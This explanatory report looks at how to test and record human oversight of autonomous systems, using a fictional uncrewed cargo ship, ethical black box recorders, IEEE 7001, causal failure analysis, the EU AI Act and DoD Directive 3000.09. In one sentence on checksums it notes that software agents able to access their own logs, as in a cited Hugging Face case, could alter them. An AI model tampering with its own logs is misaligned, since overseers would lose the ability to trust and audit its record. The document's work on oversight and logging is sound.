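The following plan uses the fictional uncrewed cargo ship, which an operator supervises from shore. The new screen lists which data the collision-avoidance software used and which it discarded. The numbers are illustrative.

The test needs 80 qualified ship's officers who could realistically do this job, with 40 assigned at random to each display. All should receive the same training as future operators. If 50 per cent of officers would catch a failure with the old display and 80 per cent with the new one, a test of this size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Students can help find confusing labels beforehand, but their results should not count towards approval.

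One group of operators uses the new screen. A control group uses the current screen, with the same software, traffic and training. The control group's screen also shows accurate information that does not help with the decision, such as engine temperature, so that both groups have a similar amount to look at.

The first part of the session is two hours of normal supervision with one unannounced failure near the end. It tests whether officers still notice a problem when they have come to expect none, so each officer can take it only once. In the second part, each officer judges 60 situations, 20 of which contain a dangerous error. By then everyone expects failures, so this part measures whether they can recognise an error when they look for one.

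**Planted failures.** These should include cases in which the system does nothing:

| Failure | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Old instruction | The software proposes a turn that follows a cancelled route. | Reject the turn and enter the new route. |
| Stale data | The radar picture stops updating, but the software treats it as current. | Slow down and use another source. |
| Object not detected | A boat is visible on camera but missing from the software's list, and the ship holds its course. | Take over. |
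| Object discounted | The software classifies a boat's echo as waves and proposes no turn. | Check the unfiltered radar and take over. |
| Function switched off | Collision avoidance does not restart after a brief power failure. | Take over and restart it. |
| Harmless error | The screen shows an outdated berth booking that does not affect the turn. | Accept the turn and report the error. |

Every dangerous failure in the test must leave evidence that an officer could find in time, or the test will measure luck. The test should also pair each scene in which the system wrongly does nothing with a similar scene in which doing nothing is right, such as one where a radar echo really is a wave. Without these scenes, an officer who took over whenever the system did nothing would get a perfect score.

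The main results are the share of officers who catch the unannounced failure and, in the second part, how often officers correctly accept or reject the system's output. After each decision, officers say what they think the system was doing and which information it had used, and the testers compare the answers with the log. Pausing the test a few times to ask questions and request predictions can show where understanding breaks down. These pauses belong in the second part, because a question about discarded echoes would tell officers what to look for. Eye-tracking can show whether officers looked at the new information. Workload and trust ratings can help explain the results but cannot make up for missed failures.

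**Pass criterion.** The testers write this down before the first session:

- With the new screen, at least 36 of 40 officers catch the unannounced failure in time, and significantly more do so than with the control screen.
- In the second part, they accept no more than 15 per cent of dangerous proposals or omissions, and a smaller share than the control group.
- They accept at least 90 per cent of sound decisions, including decisions to do nothing.
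- They correctly identify what went wrong in at least 80 per cent of the failures they catch.

The screen fails if it misses any of these. Setting the criterion in advance stops a developer from choosing whichever measure improved. If a useless display were compared with the control on six independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, it would appear to succeed on at least one about 26 per cent of the time.

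Even a pass leaves considerable uncertainty. If 36 of 40 officers catch the failure, the true rate among similar officers could still be as low as about 76 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is above 95 per cent, a company would have to test 59 officers, and all of them would have to catch the failure. If missing the failure could sink a ship, the company should add a safeguard that works without the operator.

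## Keeping records and meeting legal duties

Testers who plant a failure know what went wrong, but an investigator looking into a real failure has to work it out from whatever the system recorded at the time.

### What a record has to hold

Omissions are harder to record than actions because no event triggers an entry. A recorder that saves data only when a car brakes will miss the moment when the car should have braked but didn't. The recorder has to log every decision, including decisions to do nothing, or record continuously and save the last several minutes whenever an operator takes over.

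In this fictional record, the uncrewed cargo ship heads north at 12 knots in fog and does not slow down for a fishing boat stopped in its path.

| Part of the record | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05:00, checked against satellite time | How events on the ship and ashore line up |
| Software | Collision avoidance 4.2, filter settings of 3 May | Which program to rerun |
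| Inputs as received | Radar echo dead ahead at 1.6 miles; no transponder signal; camera picture blank | Whether the software could have detected the boat |
| Internal estimate | Waves 71%, boat 29%; echoes below 50% "boat" do not count | Whether the software discounted the boat |
| Alternatives | Hold course (cost 0), slow to 6 knots (cost 4), turn right (cost 6) | Whether it considered slowing down |
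| Overrides and status | Collision avoidance on; no command blocked | Whether another component interfered |
| Display | "Route clear" since 14:04:10; discarded echo not shown | What the operator could have known |
| Operator | Opened the chart at 14:04:40; took over at 14:11:20 | What the operator did, and when |
| Outcome | Passed 0.1 miles from the boat | How serious the omission was |

The software detected the boat but discounted it, then compared routes as if the boat were not there. A log of final choices would show only "hold course", whether the software had discounted the boat or the radar had missed it.

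The recorder has to save inputs before any filtering. A filtered radar picture would not show the boat, so an investigator might wrongly blame the radar. Recording what the display showed is just as important, because an operator who waits six minutes while the screen shows "Route clear" has made a different mistake from one who ignores a flashing echo.

If the filter is a neural network, engineers may be unable to find a readable reason for the 71 per cent. They should then keep the exact weights as part of the software version, so they can rerun the decision and test possible causes.

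### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that such a recorder must capture the robot's internal states as well as its movements. It also calls for a single compulsory standard for driverless cars.

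*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of a standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder receives time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The researchers would also like robots to use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note this would break the one-way rule.

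When the recorder's memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. If the fictional ship stored one entry a second and had room for 400, the entry for 14:05:00 would disappear at 14:11:40, 20 seconds after the operator took over. The takeover should therefore stop the recorder from overwriting earlier entries.

The draft's main weakness is how little it requires in each entry. Entries must include the time and a checksum (a number used to detect damaged data), but every field for sensors, movements and decisions is optional. Some fields need to be optional, since a robot without a gyroscope has no gyroscope reading to save. But the researchers describe decision-making as part of every intelligent robot, so they could have made the field for decisions and reasons compulsory. The draft also has no standard field for rejected alternatives, although manufacturers can add their own fields.

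The checksum detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters an entry can calculate a new checksum for it. Stronger protection would matter for software agents that can access their own logs, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, recommends that the recorder cover the operator's behaviour as well as the system's. It acknowledges that designers will find it hard to choose what to record.

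### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Investigators need more detail than operators can use. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Winfield distinguished five audiences for transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and wider society. In his example of a care robot, the elderly user should be able to ask why the robot did something unexpected, while an investigator needs logs of what happened before and during an accident.

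IEEE 7001-2021, the voluntary standard that grew out of this work, grades transparency separately for each audience, from 0 for none to 5. Applied to the fictional ship, the levels for users look like this:

| Level | What the user receives | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | The operator sees only the ship's position. |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example scenarios | The manual warns that the filter may discard faint echoes in fog. |
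| 2 | Interactive training | The operator practises with a boat that the filter discards. |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "Why did you hold your course?" "No obstacle on the route." |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | "What if a small boat were ahead?" "I would slow down if the filter accepted its echo." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | "Holding course. One faint echo ahead discarded as waves." |

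The level 3 answer describes the software's estimate correctly but would still mislead the operator. These levels describe features, so an assessor who finds a level 3 button still has to check whether its answers are true and whether operators understand them.

The higher levels for investigators require a record of the system's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as its sensor data. The ship's record shows that the system ignored the echo because of the 50 per cent rule, but it does not show why the network estimated 29 per cent. A company could meet the requirement for the rule but be unable to explain the network's estimate.

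### Working out what would have prevented a failure

An investigator who has a good record of a failure can rerun it with one earlier fact changed to see whether it still happens. This test misses causes when two were present and either alone would have been enough. Actual causality, a mathematical theory of the causes of particular past events, handles such cases by changing several facts together.

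Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied the theory to a simulated car steered by a neural network. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, treated the network as a black box and changed only its surroundings:

1. They took a run in which the car hit an obstacle, and listed the obstacles it had observed before the crash.
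2. They removed some of these obstacles and ran the simulation again.
3. They checked whether the car hit the same obstacle. A crash into a different one did not count.
4. They looked for the smallest group of obstacles that still produced the original crash.

They tested 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. An exhaustive search tries every combination of the observed obstacles. A guided search first removes obstacles at random to estimate how much each one matters, then starts with the most important. With 200 of these preliminary runs, the median results were:

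| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case, but it saved runs only on the more crowded tracks. With 15 obstacles, a quicker version that skipped the final step of shrinking the explanation needed about 207 runs, but its explanations included a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

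These explanations identify what is enough to reproduce a crash, which helps engineers who need more examples of a rare failure. They do not identify what would have prevented it. To find that, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, start from the full crash scene and look for a smallest group of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome.

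In one example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does change the outcome. The theory gives each of these two obstacles a responsibility of 1/2, which is one divided by the number of obstacles removed together.

"Changes the outcome" means only that the car no longer fails in the same way. It may hit something else, so engineers have to check that the new run is safe. Some correct answers are useless. For example, removing the obstacle that the car hit always prevents that crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, 2026) adds a measure of how large a change would have been needed. Moving an obstacle slightly may be a more informative answer than removing it.

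The same reasoning applies to the ship. Suppose engineers rerun the recorded minutes three times, once without fog, once with a transponder on the fishing boat and once with the filter's threshold at 25 per cent instead of 50. If the ship slows down each time, any of the three changes would have prevented the omission. The engineers cannot tell from this analysis which factor to blame, but the company controls only the threshold. Before lowering it, they should replay other voyages to see how often the ship would then slow down for waves.

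The King's experiments assume that the same surroundings always produce the same run. Real sensors are noisy, and a software agent may act differently on identical inputs, so an investigator would need to rerun each version several times. The investigator would also have far more facts to vary in a crash involving other road users than in the experiments, which had 15 fixed obstacles.

### The EU AI Act

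The EU AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Article 12 covers logs, Article 13 covers information for the organisation using the system (the deployer), and Article 14 covers human oversight. None of the three applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the delay for stand-alone systems the most consequential change.

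Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new deadlines first among eight changes for companies to prioritise. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as safety software for an electricity network, have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. The Act excludes purely military systems, and it applies to cars, aircraft and ships' equipment mainly through separate laws for those products.

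Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 wording, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not require anyone to keep the image when the system fails to recognise someone.

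Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 addresses the operator's problem most directly. The people overseeing a system must be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The article does not define how much understanding is enough. The understanding it requires also concerns what the system can do in general, so an overseer might meet the requirement without knowing why the system has just acted.

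The Omnibus also weakened a duty related to training. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original Article 4 required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, whereas they now have to take measures to support that understanding. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the other amendments in the text of the Act.

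### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber operations. The interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating what they have to do and what the system will do. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator could have such an interface and still not know why the weapon selected a target or which sensor it relied on.

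Another clause requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre links this addition to deep learning, which often has problems with transparency. The clause does not specify whether the operator counts as "relevant personnel", so a manufacturer might argue that only its engineers need to be able to explain the system.

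The previous version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback on status, where the 2023 version calls for "transparent" feedback. Neither passage sets a test that an interface could pass or fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) makes a similar complaint about the directive's main requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the 2023 version repeated without clarifying.

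The directive's wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. Contractors should confirm which version is in force before they rely on the 2023 text.

### Evidence an assessor could accept

| Duty | Precise part | Part left open | Possible evidence |
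|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | Which events most systems must log | Outsiders identify planted omissions from the logs alone |
| Article 13 | Topics that the instructions must cover | How transparent is "sufficiently" transparent | Staff who have read only the instructions correctly interpret new outputs |
| Article 14 | Overseers can override or stop the system | What it means to "properly understand" | Typical overseers catch planted failures and identify what went wrong |
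| Directive 3000.09, interface | Feedback on status, and procedures for switching functions on and off | What is "readily understandable" | During an exercise, trained operators predict the system's next action and stop it in time |
| Directive 3000.09, data sources | Personnel must be able to audit and explain them | Who the personnel are, and how much they must explain | A named person traces a past decision to its inputs within a set time |

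To test logs against Article 12, an assessor could plant ten omissions, two of each of the five kinds, and give the logs to an investigator who knows neither the answers nor how many there are of each kind. Someone guessing at random would identify nine or more correctly only about four times in a million. If the investigator identifies only five, the assessor can use the mistakes to find what is missing from the record. For instance, if the investigator confuses objects the system didn't detect with objects it detected but discounted, this suggests that the log lacks the system's internal estimates.

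Training certificates and signed statements from operators are much weaker evidence of understanding.

### The case for and against stricter duties

Regulators can write more exact rules than these. Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. The Pentagon requires teams that use AI to develop software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar list for autonomous weapons could include the sensor in use, the estimate that triggered a decision and what the operator saw.

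Military plans make this more urgent. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April under which AI would start actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But a person monitoring the system has to recognise a bad decision that someone or something else has already made, and vague rules on interfaces do not ensure that they can.

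Cost is a serious objection, especially for small companies. The EU's Omnibus states that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Storage is a smaller problem if the rules are selective about which data must be kept. If the fictional ship produced 5 megabytes of raw radar and camera data a second, six months of it would fill about 79 terabytes. A structured record of 2 kilobytes a second would need only 32 gigabytes. The company could keep the structured record for six months and the raw data for two days, or longer if an incident required it.

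Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a good deal about how a planner works from a log of the alternatives it rejected and how it scored them. Elimelech and colleagues point out that investigators may be unable to modify proprietary software to study it. Their method only requires running the software on altered scenes, so a regulator could require a sealed copy for reruns and let the company keep the code private. This would protect most secrets, but an investigator who can change only the inputs cannot isolate a fault inside the network.

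Detailed records can also make companies and operators uneasy, because a company's logs can be used against it in court and a recorder that tracks where operators look can be used to monitor them at work. Rules could limit who may read the operators' data and for what purpose. But if the records left out the operator altogether, it would be too easy to blame the operator for missing something the screen never showed.

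The best argument against requiring companies to give a reason for every decision is that current methods cannot always find one. A company that could not extract a reason from its neural network might supply a plausible sentence instead, and investigators could mistake it for evidence. A stricter law should require companies to keep what they need to rerun the decision, and allow them to write "no verified reason" where they have none.
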